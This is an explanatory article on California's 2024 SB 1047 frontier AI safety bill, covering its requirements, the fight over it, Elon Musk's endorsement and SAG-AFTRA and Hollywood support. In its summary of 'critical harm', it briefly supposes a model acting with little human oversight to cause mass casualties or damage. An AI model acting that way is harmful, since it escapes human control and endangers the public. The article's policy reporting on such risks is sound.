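# Elon Musk, SAG-AFTRA and Hollywood support for California's SB 1047

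## What SB 1047 would have done and who opposed it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February. The legislature passed it in the last days of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. For most of that time, the debate was mainly among AI researchers, technology companies, investors and a few members of Congress. In the five weeks before the veto, Elon Musk came out in favor of the bill, as did SAG-AFTRA, the union of about 160,000 screen actors, broadcasters and other performers, and more than 125 people from film, television and music.

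### What the bill required

Almost every duty in the bill fell on the developer of a "covered model". Under the text that went to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, by training it further on new data, became the developer of a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A state agency would have revised the operation counts every year from 2027, but the dollar figures could change only with inflation, which was important to the bill's defenders. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that, apart from a few whistleblower rules, the law would not have applied to developers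 whose models fell below the thresholds, and that changing this would have required another law.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model had helped someone create or use, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included casualties or damage on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person doing the same thing would have committed a serious crime. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a public textbook, did not count. The definition did not include deepfakes, biased decisions or lost jobs.

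Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how it would account for later modifications to the model, and when it would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The company then had to publish a copy, with trade secrets and security-sensitive passages redacted, and show the attorney general the full version on request. It also had to protect the model against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy under its control. This requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded from a public release.

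Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk remained. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. It means roughly what a sensible person in the same position would do, and it does not require certainty. In judging whether a developer had met this standard, a court could consider the quality of its protocol and whether it had followed it. The court could also compare the protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, so a company that did noticeably less than its rivals would have been in a weak position.

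From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The bill would have prohibited developers from stopping or punishing employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner. This protection would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and it would have applied even if the employer had broken no law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to think a model was dangerous.

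The attorney general would have enforced the bill by suing over violations and asking a court for an injunction or damages. The largest penalties would have applied only when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the cost threshold, those maximums would have been at least $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the thresholds and, if the legislature later funded it, started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

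### From introduction to the governor's desk

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are outside groups that help draft it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, worked through its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. Economic Security California Action had a background in the politics of corporate power, and its director, Teri Olle, described the bill in those terms. In the group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), she said that Big Tech had for decades "put profits over the public interest". Supporters were therefore already setting the public against large companies before any actor did. An early analysis by the California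 Senate Judiciary Committee already listed labor organizations among the bill's supporters, along with a number of technology companies.

The campaign advertised its support from scientists most. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, backed the bill. In a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office published in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Hinton called the bill's approach "very sensible" and asked for "legislation with real teeth". Wiener described the bill more modestly, as a "light touch" measure that would legally require the safety testing that the largest companies had already promised to do voluntarily.

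The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Opposition grew over the summer, and on 15 August Wiener announced substantial amendments. According to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, the amendments removed the requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. They also dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and sent its reports to the attorney general instead. The ban on release now applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "will", rather than "can", cause critical harm. Wiener also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care. Most of these changes favored the companies, but annual audits would now start in 2026, two years sooner than in the previous draft.

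The Assembly voted on 28 August, but published counts differ. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported 41–9, and Wiener's office announced 49–15. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists 48–16. Assembly members can add or change votes after the roll closes if the result stays the same, which probably explains the differences. The vote did not follow party lines very closely. In the official record, seven Democrats, including Evan Low, whose district was in Silicon Valley, joined nine Republicans in voting no, and two Republicans voted yes.

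The Assembly had passed an amended version of the bill, so the Senate had to vote again, on 29 August. The recorded result was 30–9, although Senator Scott Wiener's office gave it as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. In May, one senator had voted against an earlier, stricter version. Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill.

### The case against

Much of the technical opposition concerned open-source models, which anyone can download, study and alter. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found Google's AI research group, told KQED that the bill "will stifle open source AI". Ng thought it was a mistake to regulate the technology because the harm lies in particular uses of it. Ng added that if developers released fewer open models, fewer outside researchers could examine advanced AI and find its faults, making AI less safe. Fei-Fei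 Li, another Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* in August that the bill would hurt university researchers and small companies even though it did not regulate them, because they build on models that larger firms give away.

Meta had the most at stake here because it released its Llama models openly and would have had to consider what strangers might do with them. It still opposed the bill after the amendments, and CalMatters (2024) reported that it repeated its objections once the bill had passed the legislature. The final text partly addressed this complaint by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and by treating anyone who spent heavily on fine-tuning as a developer in their own right. But the protocol still had to address how other people might modify a model, and no company can supervise a copy running on someone else's machine, so the amendments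 probably resolved this objection less than any other.

Investors and several politicians argued more broadly that the bill would hurt innovation. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI startups, campaigned hard against it, and its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener that "arbitrary and shifting thresholds" would burden young companies. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, agreed that AI needed legislation but said in August that this bill would be ineffective and would punish entrepreneurs and small businesses. However, no ordinary startup comes near the bill's $100 million threshold, and the state agency had no power to lower it. The indirect effect that Li described is a stronger objection, though it is harder to measure.

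OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stressed two other points. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because national security was at stake. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action), counted 32 of the top 50 AI companies on the *Forbes* list in the state, so California had a lot to lose if Kwon was right that the bill would drive people away. Wiener answered that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving. He agreed that Congress ought to act but doubted that it would.

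Members of Congress also made the federal argument. On 15 August eight California Democrats in the House, including Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, who represents a San Francisco district, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Members of Congress rarely campaign in such numbers against a state bill from their own party, and their statements made it somewhat easier politically for a Democratic governor to veto it.

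Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee and one of the eight, wrote to Wiener that month. Her main objection was that the bill leaned toward hypothetical threats to humanity's existence and passed over harms AI was already causing, such as misinformation, discrimination and sexual deepfakes. Supporters did not really deny that the disasters lay in the future. The bill's opening findings refer to what "future development" may make possible, and in 2024 nobody outside the companies knew of a model that met both thresholds. The two sides disagreed over whether a legislature should wait for evidence of a danger when the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

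Google also opposed the bill, as did the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that Google helped to fund. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with another charge against SB 1047, regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the large companies it regulates, usually by keeping out smaller rivals. In a 2023 interview with the *Australian Financial Review*, Ng had accused big technology companies of stoking fear of extinction to win laws that would hurt open-source competitors. Critics extended this suspicion to SB 1047, whose paperwork only rich companies could easily afford. Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta, the companies that capture should have favored, all lobbied against the bill. A rule can help companies that dislike it, but their lobbying gives little reason to think that they had designed this one for themselves.

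Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the exception among the leading companies. In July it had offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it, and the August amendments adopted several, but not all, of its proposals. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this and still found parts of the text worrying or unclear. Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, but his letter made it harder for the other companies to maintain that nobody could build advanced AI under such rules.

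On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Musk's company xAI, published a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill. Writing in a personal capacity, they warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help attackers disable critical infrastructure, and said companies could feasibly test for such dangers. Many were contradicting the public position of a current or former employer, though the xAI signatories were not, because Musk had endorsed the bill two weeks earlier.

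## Elon Musk's endorsement

Musk announced his support in a post on X, the social network he owns, on the afternoon of Monday 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly voted. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* (2024), he called it "a tough call" that would "make some people upset", but wrote that, all things considered, California "should probably pass" SB 1047. He gave only a general argument, that AI should be regulated like any other technology that could endanger the public, and said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years.

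Musk did not say in the post which parts of the bill troubled him, or whether Wiener's August amendments had persuaded him. But he went further than Anthropic, whose chief executive had stopped short of asking Newsom to sign.

Musk had called for AI regulation before, though his claim of 20 years of advocacy is hard to check. His best-known public calls for regulation date from the 2010s. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months. That June he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to the pause, Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the letter, had received millions of dollars from Musk and later supported SB 1047. But in July 2023 Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, which makes the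 Grok chatbot.

### Why it surprised people

Fortune (2024) and the TechCrunch report *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) both called Musk's support unexpected. It was surprising partly because xAI was on course to train models large enough to fall under the bill. As recently as 15 August, The Nation (2024) had reported that none of the major AI companies supported it. Moving xAI out of California would not have exempted it, since the bill applied to any firm serving Californians, as *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported on the day of Musk's post.

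Musk's support for the bill was politically surprising, as was the opposition of San Francisco's Democratic mayor, London Breed. In July Musk had said he would move the headquarters of X and of his rocket company, SpaceX, from California to Texas, and he blamed a law Newsom had just signed on what schools tell parents about a child's gender identity. The same month he endorsed Donald Trump for president. He has also called Wiener "an utter scumbag" in an exchange on X, which California Globe quoted in an article attacking Wiener's legislation on sexuality. Breed came out against the bill on the same day as Musk's post. According to the *San Francisco Chronicle* story in Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters*, she agreed with the bill's overall aim but feared "unnecessary bureaucracy".

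In June, Quach (2024) reported in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* that some of the bill's backers also wanted a state law because they feared a second Trump administration would cancel President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Wiener told Quach that any president can change an executive order, so "having an actual law in place is important". Musk was therefore endorsing a bill that its supporters had designed partly to guard against a policy reversal by the candidate he was backing. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

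Musk endorsed SB 1047 on his own behalf, writing in the first person, and xAI appears never to have taken an official position. Accounts of the endorsement often conflate the two. *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who favored the bill, listed "X.AI" among the bill's supporters. The distinction matters little in one respect, since Musk controlled the company and nobody there was likely to lobby against him. But it does mean that xAI never set out in a formal letter, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, which provisions it could accept.

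### The argument over his motives

Musk had reasons to want trouble for OpenAI. He helped found it in 2015, later fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had sued it twice by the time he endorsed the bill (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). He posted his endorsement three weeks after the second suit and five days after OpenAI came out against the bill, so some people took it as another attack on the company.

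The timing fits that reading, but the bill was a poor way to hurt OpenAI. It would have placed the same duties on both companies, and xAI was less prepared for them. OpenAI had published a framework in 2023 for testing its models for dangerous capabilities, and xAI had nothing comparable.

xAI had just opened a large computing cluster, later known as Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, and some also suspected that Musk, now that the company had the machines it needed, wanted rules that would make it harder for others to catch up. The bill could in principle have had that effect, because the cost of writing protocols and hiring auditors is a greater burden for a company that has just crossed the threshold than for an established one. But xAI was barely a year old and was itself trying to catch up. Its main rivals, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, could all afford to comply, and the bill did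 not apply to companies too small to train a covered model.

The Memphis cluster would have brought xAI under the bill quickly. The California Legislature defined a "computing cluster" partly by a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Musk had advertised Memphis as holding 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which puts it at roughly that speed. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs use perhaps 40 percent of the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. Renting 100,000 chips for a month at about $2 an hour each would cost around $144 million, which is also above the bill's cost threshold.

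xAI could expect SB 1047 to cover its next large models. The company would then have had to meet the bill's requirements on safety protocols, shutdown and audits, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review each protocol every year, and keep a full copy of it for five years after the model went out of use.

The bill would also have required anyone who ran a large computing cluster to have written procedures for finding out whether customers who used enough of it to train a covered model intended to do so. This would have had little effect on xAI while it was using its Memphis cluster for its own models. By May 2026, however, it was selling computing power there to Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Big tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* (2026). That sale is also some evidence against the idea that Musk endorsed the bill to shut out competitors, although it came almost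 two years after his endorsement and he may have wanted the money.

Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* suggested that Musk's motives might be "more complicated than a simple desire for regulation", since he had called for a pause while his own AI work went ahead, "often with fewer safeguards than rivals". The charge of inconsistency is fair, but weaker safeguards make a selfish motive less likely. Courts could have judged developers against one another, so the company with the weakest safeguards had the most to change and the most to fear from a lawsuit.

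None of this establishes Musk's motives. He may have believed what he wrote and also enjoyed OpenAI's discomfort. The post committed him to little, since xAI would face compliance costs only if Newsom signed the bill, and Newsom had already warned against overregulating AI. Those costs could have made the endorsement expensive, but we don't know whether Musk expected xAI to bear them.

### Dan Hendrycks's two roles

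Dan Hendrycks connected Musk to the bill directly. He founded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's three sponsors, and had been xAI's safety adviser since 2023. In a 2021 forum post, he had predicted that Musk would rejoin "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023, though he had not foreseen his own part in it, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks played a big role in drafting SB 1047, and that xAI paid him $1 a year and gave him no equity.

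Critics accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest over another company, Gray Swan. On 19 July 2024 Pirate Wires (2024) pointed out that he had co-founded the startup, whose AI safety tools seemed suited to producing the audit data that the bill would require. Six days later Gray Swan (2024) announced that he would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. It also said that it took no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor. Hendrycks gave up the stake, which Alexander valued at about $20 million, to keep the bill free of the accusation.

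Hendrycks, Musk's safety adviser at xAI, had helped write the bill. Alexander guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's endorsement, which is plausible, although Alexander offered no evidence beyond the connection itself. If Alexander was right, the endorsement was less independent than it looked. Hendrycks had not hidden his two roles, and Quach described both in June, almost three months before Musk's post. The connection also makes it less likely that Musk misunderstood what he was supporting. The bill's duties and thresholds applied to every developer alike, and the connection would be more damaging if some provision had favored xAI.

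### Musk's record since

xAI was slow to do voluntarily what SB 1047 would have made compulsory. It published a draft framework for managing the risks of its models in February 2025 and said that an updated version would follow within three months. Five months later the update had still not appeared, and by then xAI had released a new flagship model, Grok 4. Supporting the bill had not led Musk to hold his own company to its terms in the meantime.

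After the veto, Wiener wrote a milder successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) noted that it took effect on 1 January 2026. Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have taken a public position on SB 53, although it was an obvious occasion for him to repeat his support, since it had the same author as SB 1047 and dealt with the same dangers.

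xAI did fight another California law that took effect on the same day. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available in the state to publish a high-level summary of the data they used for training. On 29 December 2025 xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that the law took its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compelled it to speak in violation of the First. It also brought a claim under the Fourteenth, as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, explained.

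On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case went on. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. California's Department of Justice called the ruling a "key win", according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). But the law firm Jones Walker cautioned in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) that the judge had decided only that xAI was not entitled to emergency relief, and had left open whether the law is constitutional.

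A person can consistently support SB 1047 and oppose AB 2013, because SB 1047 was about catastrophes and AB 2013 is mainly about telling the public what data went into a model. SB 1047 would also have let companies redact trade secrets from the protocols they published. xAI's free-speech claim is harder to reconcile with Musk's support for SB 1047, since that bill would have forced developers to publish information too. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law*, thought the case worth following for its constitutional arguments even though AB 2013 requires little of developers. If the courts accepted a broad form of xAI's free-speech argument, companies could use it against safety laws like the one Musk endorsed.

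In April 2026 xAI also sued to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act, which mainly addresses discrimination by automated systems. But xAI, Google and Microsoft agreed that year to give the federal government early access to their models for review, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

Musk's view of regulation also seems to have shifted. In 2024 he compared AI with other products that governments regulate, and backed a bill that would have let the state's attorney general sue developers. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he proposed that rival laboratories review one another's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. Models would still face outside scrutiny under this proposal, but companies would do most of the judging.

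Musk still says that the danger is real. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to improve their models more slowly, Musk answered on X, "Dario is right", according to an AFP story in Gulf News, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). Amodei had also promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman said that OpenAI would commit to something similar. AFP reported no such promise from Musk. His reply takes the same view of the risk as the 2023 letter and the 2024 post, but only the 2024 post supported a law that would have bound his own company.

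## The actors' union and the artists' letter

Performers had been fighting over AI for more than a year by the time SB 1047 reached Newsom. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA went on strike against the film and television studios for 118 days. Lovely (2024), in *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, a report for The Verge, describes AI as perhaps the biggest obstacle to a settlement. Actors feared that a studio could scan them once and then use a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of their voice or likeness, instead of hiring them again. The contract that ended the strike requires studios to get a performer's informed consent before making a replica and to pay for using it.

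A union contract binds only the companies that sign it, so SAG-AFTRA also wanted laws that would apply to everyone. It backed two California bills in 2024. AB 2602 prohibits contract terms that let a company use a digital replica in place of work the performer would have done in person, unless the contract describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms and a lawyer or union represented the performer. AB 1836 prohibits the use of a dead performer's replica without the estate's consent, and it ended exemptions that film and television had under earlier law. The state Senate approved AB 2602 37 to 1. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director and chief negotiator, called it "one of our top legislative priorities" in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024).

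Newsom signed both bills on 17 September at the union's Los Angeles headquarters, with Crabtree-Ireland and the union's president, Fran Drescher, beside him. According to SAG-AFTRA's account, Crabtree-Ireland partly credited Joely Fisher, the union's secretary-treasurer, who had lobbied the governor's office. About three dozen other AI bills were still waiting for Newsom's signature, and Fortune (2024) called SB 1047 the most momentous of them.

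SB 1047 would have done nothing about replicas, so the union had to give some other reason for supporting it.

### The union letter

SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom about SB 1047 before the ceremony. The exact date of the letter is unclear, but the union posted on X on 10 September calling for support for the bill, and Lovely published the letter the next day in The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom*.

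The union wrote that it knew "all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", citing its members' experience of nonconsensual deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses. But it also described the bill's main requirement, that developers test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. The union called SB 1047 "a measured first step" toward protecting its members and the public.

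The link between these two sets of dangers is loose, because the bill did not cover deepfakes or stolen likenesses. It makes more sense as an argument from experience, since performers had seen what happens when companies release a technology before anyone has set rules for it and did not want to repeat this with a more dangerous one.

The letter also weakened Zoe Lofgren's objection that the bill neglected present harms such as sexual deepfakes. SAG-AFTRA represented some of the people suffering those harms, and it evidently did not think a law on catastrophes would hinder laws on deepfakes. Lofgren was still right that SB 1047 would not have helped those people.

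Lovely reported that this was the first time the union had backed an AI bill that did not directly concern its own industry. The union's list of AI legislation for 2024 included 18 other state and federal bills, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright. Unions with less obvious reasons to care about AI also supported SB 1047. The Service Employees International Union, which has nearly two million members, backed it before SAG-AFTRA did, and the Iron Workers and California's main labor federation eventually supported it too.

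Two women's groups wrote to Newsom at about the same time. The National Organization for Women (NOW), a feminist group with around 500,000 members, had campaigned against deepfakes. Its president, Christian Nunes, argued that the disasters AI experts warned of "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". Her claim is easier to defend for deepfake pornography, which mostly targets women, than for an attack on a power grid. Nunes told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold Big Tech accountable.

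Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California, was more worried about future AI. It warned of a "race to develop the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late to impose safeguards. Both groups compared AI with social media, and Fund Her's president, Valerie McGinty, said the harm social media had done to children was proving difficult to reverse. Nunes also reminded Newsom that women had voted for him "time and time again".

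On 19 September several organizations, including performers' groups, asked Newsom in a joint letter to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI later challenged in court. The voice actors' association NAVA (2024) published the letter on its website.

### The artists' letter

Hollywood's open letter came out on Tuesday 24 September, a week after the ceremony at the union's headquarters and six days before Newsom's deadline. More than 125 actors, directors, producers, musicians and other entertainment figures had signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action said more than 180 artists supported the bill.

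The signers told Newsom that they were "genuinely grateful" for the two replica laws. They said SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but "about protecting everyone". This pre-empted the suspicion that Hollywood was asking for another favor for itself. The claim was accurate, since the bill offered performers nothing beyond what it offered other Californians.

The artists then wrote that disasters caused by AI had once been "the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore". They cited the AI employees' letter of 9 September and argued that SB 1047 would put in place "the safeguards these industry insiders are asking for", according to the text that Deadline printed. This was a sensible approach for people with no technical expertise, but they added no evidence of their own about the risk, so their letter was only as strong on that point as the employees' warning.

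The signers also accused the bill's "billionaire opponents" of dismissing these concerns as fantastical. Some of the opponents were billionaires, but Musk, one of the richest people in the world, was on the artists' side. He was an awkward ally for them in other ways. Newsom had just signed laws against deepfakes in political advertising, and Musk accused him in response of wanting to "ban free speech", according to The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024). The musician Grimes, Musk's former partner, signed the artists' letter.

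The signers pointed out that the bill had passed by large majorities and that a poll had found 77 percent support for it. They told Newsom that most of them lived in California and added, "We are your supporters. We voted for you." They said they wanted to keep believing that he would stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants".

Several of the signers had ties to Newsom. The director J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. Abrams, the television producer Shonda Rhimes and the actors Mark Hamill, Alyssa Milano and Mark Ruffalo had backed him in 2021, when his opponents forced a recall election. Jane Fonda had campaigned alongside him against oil drilling, and Newsom had inducted the director Ava DuVernay into the California Hall of Fame. The other signers included Pedro Pascal, Jessica Chastain, Alec Baldwin, Mahershala Ali, Judd Apatow and the songwriter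 Diane Warren.

Union leaders Drescher, Crabtree-Ireland and Fisher also signed the letter, as did 12 members of the national board, including Sean Astin and Rosie O'Donnell. The letter was not formally a union document, but so many union officers signed it that Newsom could hardly have treated it as separate from the union.

Some signers were less grateful than the letter suggested. An anonymous person in contact with them told Lovely that some felt Newsom had "played them". They suspected he had signed the replica laws with such ceremony so the public would think he had approved every AI bill artists cared about, and that he would then veto the "big one". Others trusted him to sign it.

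### Who organized it

The letter appeared on a website under the name Artists for Safe AI. Neither Lovely nor the Los Angeles Times identified an organization behind that name. The anonymous person told Lovely that one of the signers had written the letter, which Lovely took as a sign of genuine enthusiasm.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who opposed the bill, gave a different account of the artists' involvement. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, he wrote that Encode Justice, one of the sponsors, had "recruited more than one hundred members" of SAG-AFTRA to support the bill. Ball did not say how he knew this. But the anonymous person had a reason to make the letter look spontaneous. The two accounts could both be true, because a signer could have written the text while Encode Justice collected the names.

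The sponsors were looking for celebrities. About two weeks before the deadline, on a campaign page titled *Help spread the word!*, they asked "creators and influencers" to post short videos calling on Newsom to sign. They offered to supply talking points or a draft script and to comment on the results. By the time the artists' letter was published, at least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had posted in support of the bill, including Ruffalo, Milano, Astin, Piper Perabo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Some may have accepted the offer, but there is no evidence that any read from a script.

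After the veto, the sponsors offered journalists interviews with Ruffalo and four of the union's leaders through a contact at the Center for AI Safety, so they were working with some of the most prominent signers by the end of September. It is unclear when that cooperation began, which signer wrote the letter, and who gathered the signatures or paid for the website. The sponsors' involvement makes it harder to describe the letter as the product of a spontaneous movement within Hollywood, though finding supporters was part of their job, and people can sincerely support a cause that someone else brought to their attention.

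### What the signers believed

Ball also questioned the actors' reasons. He wrote that they "did not know much about catastrophic risk from AI", that some of them dismissed the possibility altogether, and that they would support anything that "hurts AI" because they disliked the technology. Scott Alexander, who favored SB 1047, similarly wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the union sounded in its letter as if it would support "basically any anti-AI legislation", however remote from its own concerns. But he saw a more specific interest in existential risk in the artists' letter.

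The union's record does not fit this very well. California's legislature passed more than 40 AI bills in 2024, so a union that would support anything against AI could have backed many bills, but SAG-AFTRA had never before backed one from outside its industry. It had not tried to ban AI from its own industry either. Both the 2023 contract and AB 2602 allow replicas if performers agree to them on fair terms. However, Drescher said at the signing ceremony that AI threatened "workers in all fields" and that no technology should enter society "without extreme caution", which is close to the general wariness that Ball described.

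The comedian Adam Conover seems to be the kind of supporter Ball had in mind. In a video urging Newsom to sign, Conover called himself "a big critic of AI" and said that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing". He also said that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them. These views are consistent, because much of SB 1047 was about people using AI to build weapons or attack infrastructure, which someone can worry about without believing in a robot uprising.

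Ruffalo said in an Instagram video that AI could aid "terrorist attacks", "steal jobs" and create deepfakes. Only the first of these had much to do with SB 1047, but a viewer could easily have thought the bill would protect jobs.

Other signers were more precise. Astin, who is best known for *The Lord of the Rings* and had recently completed a master's degree in public administration, sent Newsom his own detailed letter the same day. He argued that the state still needed SB 1047 because it was "the only bill that seeks to regulate the largest" language models and computer clusters. He described the bill's scope correctly, and his argument suggests a more specific concern than a dislike of AI, since the bill would leave most AI products alone.

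Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor on the union's national board, had helped negotiate the end of the strike. He told Lovely that performers were "the canaries in the coal mine" and that the strike had made them acutely aware of how much AI would change. He compared Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. "I'm not afraid of AI," he said, adding that he only wanted guardrails on it.

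At least two of the signers had shown an interest in catastrophic risk well before September. Alexander described Gordon-Levitt as a long-time member of effective altruism, a movement that has supported much of the work on AI risk. Gordon-Levitt is married to Tasha McCauley, who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 as a member of OpenAI's board. Adam McKay directed *Don't Look Up*, a satire about people who ignore an approaching comet. AI safety advocates had adopted the film as a metaphor for their own situation.

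Lovely's anonymous contact said that many signers had read the whole bill and had opinions on particular provisions. If that were true of most of them, it would answer Ball's charge of ignorance, but the claim comes from one person who wanted the campaign to succeed. Ball was probably right about some signers. He was wrong about Astin and George. Most of the others said too little in public for anyone to know.

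### Later campaigns

In 2025 the union returned to its own industry's concerns and backed AB 412, a California bill that would require developers to disclose when they use copyrighted material to train generative AI. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told a committee that it "merely provides the copyright holder with notice", according to KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento*.

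Astin became the union's president in 2025. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'* reported that he and Crabtree-Ireland praised California's leaders that October, after Newsom signed SB 683, another law protecting people's likenesses. The union had evidently stayed on good terms with the governor despite his veto of SB 1047. In 2024 Astin had argued for regulating the largest models, but as president he also had to look after members whose most immediate worry was still replicas.

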